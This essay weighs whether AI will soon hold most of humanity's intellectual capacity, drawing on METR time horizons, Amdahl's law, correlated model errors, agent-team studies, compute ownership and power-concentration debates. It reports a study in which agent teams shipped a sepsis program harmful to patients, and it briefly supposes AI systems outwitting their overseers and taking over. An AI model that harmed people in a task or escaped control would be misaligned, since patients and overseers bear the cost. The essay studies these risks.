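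The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked an earlier version of the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the new tasks, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

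Multiplying task length by the same factor may not raise difficulty by the same amount either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

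METR warns that a time horizon of a given length does not mean AI can do all the work that takes people that long. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. The people it times are skilled but new to the project. A programmer who has worked on the same code for years might finish a "week-long" task much sooner.

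Horizons seem to be far shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google released about their internal use. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison tests an extrapolation of METR's results, not METR's own measurements. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

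### Mathematics and AI research

Some of AI's most impressive work is in mathematics and physics. According to Hinchcliffe, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had solved two problems in theoretical physics, and that a system of about 1,000 agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a theorem means writing its proof in such detail that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had already proved Fermat's in the 1990s, so the result shows speed and accuracy more than originality.

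AI's ability to do AI research would matter more to Altman's forecast, since AI that improved AI could increase the share of intellectual work it can do. METR examined Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, unreleased models' scores and interviews with staff. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. According to Globaia's summary, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly because AI helped researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

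Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

AI can already beat people at narrow research problems with a clear score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results in a forum. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. But the computing cost about $18,000, less than hiring twenty researchers for a week.

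### Where AI is still weak

AI is weaker when the work depends on judgement. For its November report, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the results useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Hong and colleagues saw a similar weakness at Epoch AI, where models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

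Anthropic's measurements of research judgement, which The Next Web reports, look better for AI. At difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. These results may not conflict with METR's, because choosing a next step is a small decision within a project whose goal is already fixed, whereas designing a test means deciding what is worth measuring. The researchers may also have chosen unusually badly at the moments Anthropic counted as difficult.

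Most agents also struggle to work for long stretches without a person to steer them. The ORGWorld benchmark tests agents on simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). A real project that lasted months would give even Fable 5.2 many more chances to fail.

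Some intellectual work also requires a body. A surveyor has to look behind the plaster, and a nurse notices how a patient moves. Robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in Anthropic's study, but little of what nurses and general repair workers do, even in highly controlled surroundings. They are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices kept falling at their past rate, that share would take 40 years to reach 10%.

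The work that neither robots nor language models can do is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Anthropic lists regulation and people's preferences as further barriers to robots, and language models may face similar ones. For example, a client may want a human lawyer to be responsible for the advice, however good the model's draft. Lack of local knowledge is another obstacle. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and on things that colleagues know but never wrote down. A company could record more of this for a model, so the obstacle may shrink even if the model doesn't improve.

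### Why the gaps matter more than the average

If AI does 80% of a job instantly and people must do the rest, a ten-hour job still takes two hours. Output per person therefore rises at most fivefold, however good AI becomes at its own part. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about the gains from running parts of a program in parallel. In general form, Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

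Here p is the share of the job that AI speeds up, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. With p at 80%, an AI that works ten times as fast as a person makes the whole job 3.6 times as fast, and an infinitely fast one makes it five times as fast. That limit rises to ten times with p at 90% and 100 times with p at 99%. Economists call the remaining tasks bottlenecks.

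Average coverage doesn't show where the bottlenecks are. Suppose one model can do 80% of the work in every job, and another can do all of the work in four jobs out of five and none in the fifth. Both have 80% coverage. With the first model, every job still needs a person for the remaining 20%, so output can rise at most fivefold in any job. The second could raise output in four of the jobs as far as the hardware allowed, but wouldn't raise it in the fifth.

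Small failure rates also compound within a job. If a project has 20 essential steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the project correctly only 36% of the time unless someone catches its mistakes. Checking then becomes a bottleneck. At the rate Fable 5.2 achieved on the Remote Labor Index, a client who received 100 projects could use about 41 of them, but would have to check the projects to find out which ones.

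Bottlenecks matter in AI research too, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that research staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. In Amdahl's formula, that would mean that faster staff speed up 62.5% of the process, so even infinitely fast staff could not push progress beyond about 2.7 times its old pace. This limit depends on Redwood's guess, and another model it cites would require staff to work eight times as fast to double the pace.

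One reply is that p keeps rising. The best score on the Remote Labor Index grew more than 16-fold in about a year, and AI now routinely does work that it could not do in 2025. Forecasters have often been too cautious. Cotra predicted in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, and thought that more than 40 hours was unlikely (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A model had reached 12 hours by early March, and the best models had reached roughly 40 by November. But the Remote Labor Index can't keep growing at its recent pace for long, because one more doubling would take the best score to 83% and a second would take it past 100%.

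Another reply is that people can reorganise work around the gaps in what AI can do. Amdahl's law assumes the job is fixed, but a company with cheap AI labour would not keep doing the same things in the same proportions. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog dismisses the fraction of work done by AI as a measure for this reason. A team that can't tell which of ten research ideas is best doesn't need to choose well if agents can test all ten in a day. Its weak judgement uses more computing time but doesn't stop the work. So where experiments are cheap and have a clear score, the 97% result is a better guide to what AI can do than METR's test-design task.

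Reorganising may already be working at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strong decline in returns that would prevent research from speeding up further. That counts against a low ceiling on the speed-up, although Anthropic's redactions make the finding hard to check. But trying everything doesn't help when an experiment takes years or when a mistake could kill someone, as it could if a hospital tested ten treatments on one patient to find the best.

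### Superhuman at what?

Altman's argument depends on AI of superhuman quality. The evidence for such AI is strongest in mathematics, programming and some narrow research, where agents produce better results than people or similar results much faster. Computers can check answers in these fields, which helps developers train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works much less well when success is hard to define or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

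In design, animation and much other freelance work, even the best model's results are usually below professional standard. The evidence does not support claims of superhuman quality in work that depends on judgement, trust or physical presence. Results in mathematics and physics partly support Altman's example of AI doing better research than the best scientists, but most sciences also require people to choose the questions and run physical experiments. His other example, running a major company, consists mostly of the kind of work AI does worst.

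No broad test yet shows AI completing more than half of human intellectual work to a professional standard. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, close enough that a better model could soon pass half, but the index covers only self-contained work that a freelancer can do at a computer.

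## Do a million copies of one model count as a million minds?

Estimates of how many workers' worth of AI the hardware could run multiply the work of one session by the number of sessions, which assumes that the millionth copy adds as much as the first. Altman's forecast depends on the same assumption to get from one superintelligent system to most of the world's intellectual capacity. But copies of a model are far more alike than people are, because they all run from the same file of numbers. They differ only in the instructions and documents they receive and in the randomness in how their text is generated.

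On separate tasks, this hardly matters. If a million copies each translate a different contract, the expected number of good translations is a million times what one copy would produce, even if the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive this for n attempts that each succeed with probability s. The correlation between any two attempts, r, is 0 if they succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together:

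expected successes = n × s

variance of successes = n × s × (1 − s) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Correlation affects only the variance, so it makes the total less predictable without lowering the average. Suppose each copy has a 95% chance of getting its contract right. If the copies' mistakes are independent, the success rate across a million contracts will typically be within 0.02 percentage points of 95%. If the correlation between mistakes, r, is just 0.01, the rate will typically be about 2 points off. Mistakes can be correlated because a legal phrase that the model misunderstands can spoil every contract that contains it. Counts of AI workers are therefore valid as averages for work that divides into separate tasks, which probably includes most office work.

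### Many judges, one question

When all the copies work on the same question, such as whether a company should buy a rival, extra copies soon add very little. For n equally accurate judges whose errors correlate at r, the number of independent judges whose average opinion would be equally reliable is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula in the 1960s for surveys, since people in the same household tend to give similar answers. Averaging n independent opinions divides the variance by n, but a correlation of r between them multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r. At r = 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, a hundred to 3.26, and a million to 3.33. The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r.

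AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

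Better models may be more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, found the same pattern. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this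 agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can also mislead people who answer independently.

| Judges | Number | Average error correlation | Effective number | Limit for any number of such judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven companies (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
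| People (Kohli) | 10 | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 | 6–12 |

The last row matters for Altman's comparison because, by the same formula, a million people judging one of these questions would be worth only 6 to 12 independent judges. That is two to five times the limit for Kohli's models. The test also favours people, because it treats their majority answer as correct and so never counts a mistake that most of them share.

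The effective number measures how reliable an average is, not how often the majority is right. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five small open ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of the three frontier models.

### Many attempts by one model

Those panels consisted mostly of different models. With copies of a single model, the limit is set by the model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick examined five sets of attempts by a small 2024 model at 500 mathematics problems. Its success rate on a given problem barely changed from one set to the next, so each attempt was like another roll of the same loaded die. More attempts make it more certain that the answer the model is most likely to give will come up most often.

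If a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a million copies that vote will almost certainly choose that wrong answer. If the percentages are swapped, they will almost certainly choose the right one. Voting can help a lot, but most of the benefit comes early. In the data Bay and Yearick used, a single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting across 64 attempts raised this to 45%, and going on to 256 added almost nothing.

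Yet at least one of the 256 attempts was right for 88% of the problems, so a checker that could always tell right answers from wrong ones would have nearly doubled the score. In the invented example, ten attempts include a right answer 97% of the time, although a vote would usually miss it.

Programming often has such checkers, because a computer can run tests on the code. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a model attempt real software problems repeatedly. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, beating the 43% that the best system of the time solved in a single attempt. Even so, 250 times as many attempts solved only 3.5 times as many problems, because the easy problems need few attempts and extra copies mostly solve them again.

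Most checkers make mistakes, and this puts a ceiling on what extra copies can achieve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for the ceiling when a system submits one of the answers its checker has accepted:

ceiling = right answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

If 20% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 18% of all answers are right and accepted, and 8% are wrong and accepted. The submitted answer will therefore be right at most 69% of the time, however many copies run. That is much better than 20%, but a million copies would do no better than a few dozen. Using more AI judges as checkers doesn't necessarily help, because they share errors too. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

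Today's models would solve most of the problems in these older tests on the first attempt, but the difference between voting and checking remains. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026), which tested reasoning about cause and effect, voting stopped improving after 16 attempts, while a program that checked the logic kept finding better answers up to 32, the most the test allowed. Models can sometimes check their own work. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a model choosing among its own three attempts at difficult web searches closed about 70% of the gap between making a single attempt and always picking the best of the three.

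### Do copies have different ideas?

Some work calls for many different answers, such as names for a product or directions for research. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

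In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will look similar even if the ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study cannot show that a thousand people would be more varied. But when the critics asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, so the default answers understate how many ideas a model can offer.

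### Teams of agents

Copies can also divide a job among themselves instead of all answering the same question. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, teams running the same model did only 3 points worse on safety than single agents.

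The sepsis teams did worse mainly because each programmer finished its own part and nobody took responsibility for the whole. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Those three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements raised the teams to about the level of single agents. The experiment is weak evidence of how much work a team can do, because a program that treats fewer patients also saves more money. But it shows that nine copies can produce a program that one copy working alone would have rejected.

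*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, such as a calendar or a computing budget. In the budget test, 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, with a shared computing budget too small for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

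Agents often read messages too late to use them. In another test, agents arranged group meals and trips in which one person had a special request. The agent placing the order was almost always sent the request, but it had read the request before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the team tried again without the block.

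These tests put teams at a disadvantage, because Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that a single agent could handle. Extra agents could add little but still had to coordinate. On a job too large for one agent, even a badly organised team might do better than a single copy. Communication also uses computing power that could go to other work. Running the teams with messaging once through 74 of the scenarios used about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens for all the arrangements tested.

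Copies can get in each other's way even when they aren't working together. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When all the agents received a warning that others might follow a tip about the route, most of them reacted the same way and crowded onto one road. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided.

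### Why people's numbers don't simply add up either

People differ partly because they know different things. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs consists of facts about particular times and places, which no central planner could collect. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half-empty. Copies of a model start with the same general knowledge and learn such facts only by being told them or looking them up. A million sessions with a million users contain a lot of local knowledge, but most of it comes from the users.

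Human groups may also have abilities that adding up their members' abilities would miss. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a variety of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and their members' average intelligence only weakly predicted how well they did. Groups did better when members took turns speaking and were good at reading emotions. Other psychologists disputed these findings in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several studies and found little support for a general group ability, while Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' own IQ explained most of the differences between groups. A 2021 analysis of 22 studies, co-written by Woolley, again found evidence of a general group ability and concluded that how a group worked together mattered more than its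 members' individual skill. If that is right, counting people or agents is not enough to measure a group's capacity.

Adding researchers has also brought diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One reason is that the easier discoveries come first. Another is that people working at the same time duplicate each other's work, which economists often represent like this:

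new ideas = constant × researchers^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas, but if it is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as many ideas. Economists have no agreed value for λ, and it could be higher or lower for AI than for people. Copies that all favour the same approach would duplicate more work, but they could also consult a shared record of everything the others had tried, which human laboratories rarely have.

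### Making copies more useful together

A major advantage of copies over people is that they can share what they learn more easily. A developer can train a model once and give every copy the improved version, whereas a surgeon cannot hand 20 years of practice to a colleague. Copies can also share findings during a project, as the nine Claude agents did in Anthropic's research experiment. But mistaken findings spread just as easily, and copies that have read the same notes are even more alike.

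Giving copies different roles or information can make them less alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared a limited resource. One model's average number of completed tasks rose from 6.00 to 7.25 when each agent in a group received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Another model, Claude Haiku, always chose the same option regardless of the numbers.

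More information doesn't help if a group of agents can't combine it. Thomson Reuters describes a game in which each agent sees a different piece of a flag and the group has to identify it. Accuracy rose until there were about 16 agents and then fell, although each new agent brought a new piece. Better organisation might move that peak. In a test by Paliskara and colleagues, agents had to book urgent patients into a full clinic. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 71% of the time, and a single agent succeeded 84% of the time. When the teams had clearer instructions about when and how to book, their success rate rose to 95%.

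Large numbers of copies are most useful when they can search in different directions and a computer can check what they find. If a million copies try to prove a theorem, 999,999 can fail as long as one succeeds and a proof checker confirms it. According to Paliskara and colleagues, OpenAI used a large number of agents working together for its result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Running a major company, one of Altman's examples, is much less suited to this kind of search. A company can usually try only one strategy at a time and may wait years for the result, so a million copies advising the same chief executive would add little to the advice of the first few.

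## Would more capacity mean more output, or more power?

Counts of chips or agents measure only what the hardware in data centres could do, not what people use it for or who decides what it does. A chief executive with a million AI advisers, for example, can still ignore all of them. Data centres might overtake humanity on such a count while machines still did little of the world's paid work and made few of its decisions.

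### What customers pay for machine work

Customer spending is one measure of use. Li and Bye project that the leading developers' annual revenue will grow fivefold each year to about $1 trillion at the end of 2027, which implies roughly $200 billion at the end of 2026. Growth has sometimes been faster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May.

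People earn far more in total than the developers do. The world's output is around $115 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that workers, including the self-employed, receive a little over half of it, or about $60 trillion. The developers' revenue is about 0.3% of that labour income. If half of labour income pays for intellectual work, their revenue is still less than 1% of what people earn for such work.

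Revenue understates how much work AI does, because the price of a given result falls so quickly. Suppose a law firm pays $1,300 to have an AI model review a batch of contracts. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a 13-fold annual decline in price, at which the same job would cost $100 a year later. The model would do the same work for the firm, but its share of the firm's spending would fall by more than 90%. If total revenue rose fivefold in the same year, customers could buy up to 65 times as much work of last year's quality. Most customers spend part of the saving on better models, so the number of jobs grows by less, but the jobs also get harder.

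Another option is to price the machines' work at human wages. *Compute as People* estimated that an hour of expert work took about $6 of API use. If all $200 billion bought work at that rate, experts charging $60 an hour would have charged $2 trillion for the same work, about 3% of world labour income. This method errs on the high side instead, since many customers would never have paid $60 for what they got for $6. But revenue also leaves out most use of free chatbots. A reasonable range for late 2026 is therefore 0.3% to a few per cent, far below half.

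Investment in AI is several times larger than revenue from it. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, by Epoch AI's count. In the United States, AI data centres, hardware and networking made up 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter, twice their earlier share. Much of AI's visible contribution to output so far has therefore come from building capacity. Epoch AI also estimates that official statistics have understated American growth by 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of what Nvidia earns in the country from chips made abroad. It estimates that the gap could reach two points by 2028. Altman therefore has some reason to doubt that GDP will track what AI does.

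### Adoption and productivity

In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published with the pollster Ipsos in August 2026, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. Firms' spending has changed less. The payments company Stripe, whose co-founder John Collison interviewed Altman in October, spends about 1% of its operating costs on AI tokens, according to *OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future* (Parekh, 2026). Stripe is a software company that works closely with AI developers, so the average firm probably spends a smaller share.

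A capable model makes higher productivity possible but doesn't guarantee it, a distinction basic to *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026). Early measurements support this. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed more than 5,000 customer-support staff and found that an AI assistant helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools on code they knew well, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their time on average, while their pay and hours hardly changed.

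All three studies used models that are now badly out of date, and the programmers in METR's study would probably get a different result today. METR's more recent finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, suggests that the gains can be large where a company reorganises around the technology. Few companies have Anthropic's staff or its reasons to reorganise. Better models alone won't remove one explanation for the Danish result, which is that a worker who finishes a report an hour early produces more only if there is other useful work to do and the employer notices the spare hour.

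In August 2026, Altman said he had been wrong about how quickly AI would change the economy after GPT-4, and that society would need longer to adapt than he had thought (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Stewart reports that the United States received 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 and China about 10%. At the end of 2025, Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta owned about a tenth.

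OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimated how much each leading laboratory was using in December 2025:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use | Share of about 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
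| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

The estimates are rough, especially for DeepMind, whose true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five laboratories used less than 40% of the AI hardware in operation. The rest ran smaller companies' models, open models that anyone can download, and systems very unlike chatbots. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's computing went to recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

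OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which the two start with 20% of it and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. After three years, at the end of 2028, they would have 47%. If these growth rates held and Altman's forecast had come true by then, two companies would be using almost half of the computing power behind most of the world's intellectual capacity.

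### Altman's case for sharing it

Altman has said repeatedly since New Delhi that AI should not concentrate power in a few companies. In *Our principles* (2026), published in April, he contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He used the second to justify OpenAI's spending, arguing that giving everyone a lot of AI requires building a great deal of infrastructure and making it cheap. He said this was why OpenAI buys "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". In June he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), they argued that concentrated power makes societies fragile and that a few institutions must not control most of the capability.

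By August he had added a warning about safety measures. He told the podcaster David Senra that people frightened of losing control of AI might agree to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and so hand control to a few people. Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous systems.

The obvious objection is that OpenAI would be one of the few. Wheatley points out that OpenAI released two open models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed. Customers who rent a model can use it, but the company decides what it costs, what it will refuse to do and when to withdraw it. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity, which reached American farms from power stations the farmers didn't own. But regulators set prices for most of those power companies, whereas AI companies set their own. OpenAI has also changed its mind about whom it answers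 to. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed a plan to weaken the nonprofit parent's control of OpenAI. It quotes Altman's 2017 explanation that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions "to benefit shareholders".

Altman seems aware of the tension. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October on a staff meeting where he discussed three ways to develop superintelligence safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) gives the details in Chinese. An international agency could inspect the most advanced developers, the main laboratories could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop everyone else. Altman preferred the first option and rejected the third, but told staff that OpenAI could not afford to fall behind in the meantime. Every competitor can say the same, which strengthens the case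 for an outside agency but doesn't make one likely soon.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories could raise these limits as safety methods improve. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. It suggests measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model's score is the same whether ten copies are running or ten billion. Laboratories could therefore stay within the limit while data centres came to hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by running more copies.

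### The argument that a larger total would win

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse make the fullest case that the total matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, measure AI's research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. They then estimate how fast it could grow with no improvement in the quality of the models:

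10 (cheaper to run) × 2.5 (more hardware) = 25 times as many AI researchers each year

Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, or by 2,400%, which is the basis for the claim that it is growing 600 times as fast. The gap looks smaller when measured in doubling times. AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort about every 18 years, a ratio of around 80. Even at that ratio, the human contribution would become negligible soon after the two totals came close.

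The starting point matters less than one might expect. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. With 25-fold annual growth, they would match the world's 10 million human researchers in under a year and a half and outnumber all 8 billion people after three and a half years. With fivefold annual growth, the paper's cautious scenario, reaching those levels would take about three and seven years.

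To get from research effort to technology, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for duplicated work, and the negative power allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A century of progress at the usual pace would fit into ten years if effort grew about 600-fold in that time, and in the cautious scenario it grows 10-million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and drug trials would slow things down, and they allow for this by requiring much more cognitive effort. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

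Much of the apparently enormous margin comes from the form of the equation. In a footnote, they try a version in which extra researchers run out of useful work to do in parallel. Multiplying effort by 10 million then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to just under 20%, barely above the tenfold speed-up they need, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Epoch AI raised a similar doubt in July 2026, writing that even millions of automated researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

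MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways that more AI capacity could become power. AI systems with goals of their own might outwit the people in charge of them and take over, or those people might use AI to take over from everyone else. Dictators have always relied on soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, but robot soldiers and AI officials might not refuse. A company with a temporary lead could also buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before its rivals saw their value. The paper recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping access to the best models open to many parties, which is close to what Altman says he wants.

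In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against "the world", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with help from four strong advisers, and won. The paper uses this game to show that a gain in quality can be worth a vast number of people, but the example also raises a difficulty, because it shows that the side with the larger total capacity can lose.

### Capability without control

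In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject the link between capability and power. They expect AI to transform the world much as electricity did, over decades and under human direction. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people gained it mostly by making tools while their brains stayed the same. AI is another such tool. A model becomes powerful only if people give it access to money, machines or authority, which they can do step by step. Companies already limit software by auditing it, monitoring it and giving it only the permissions a job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work.

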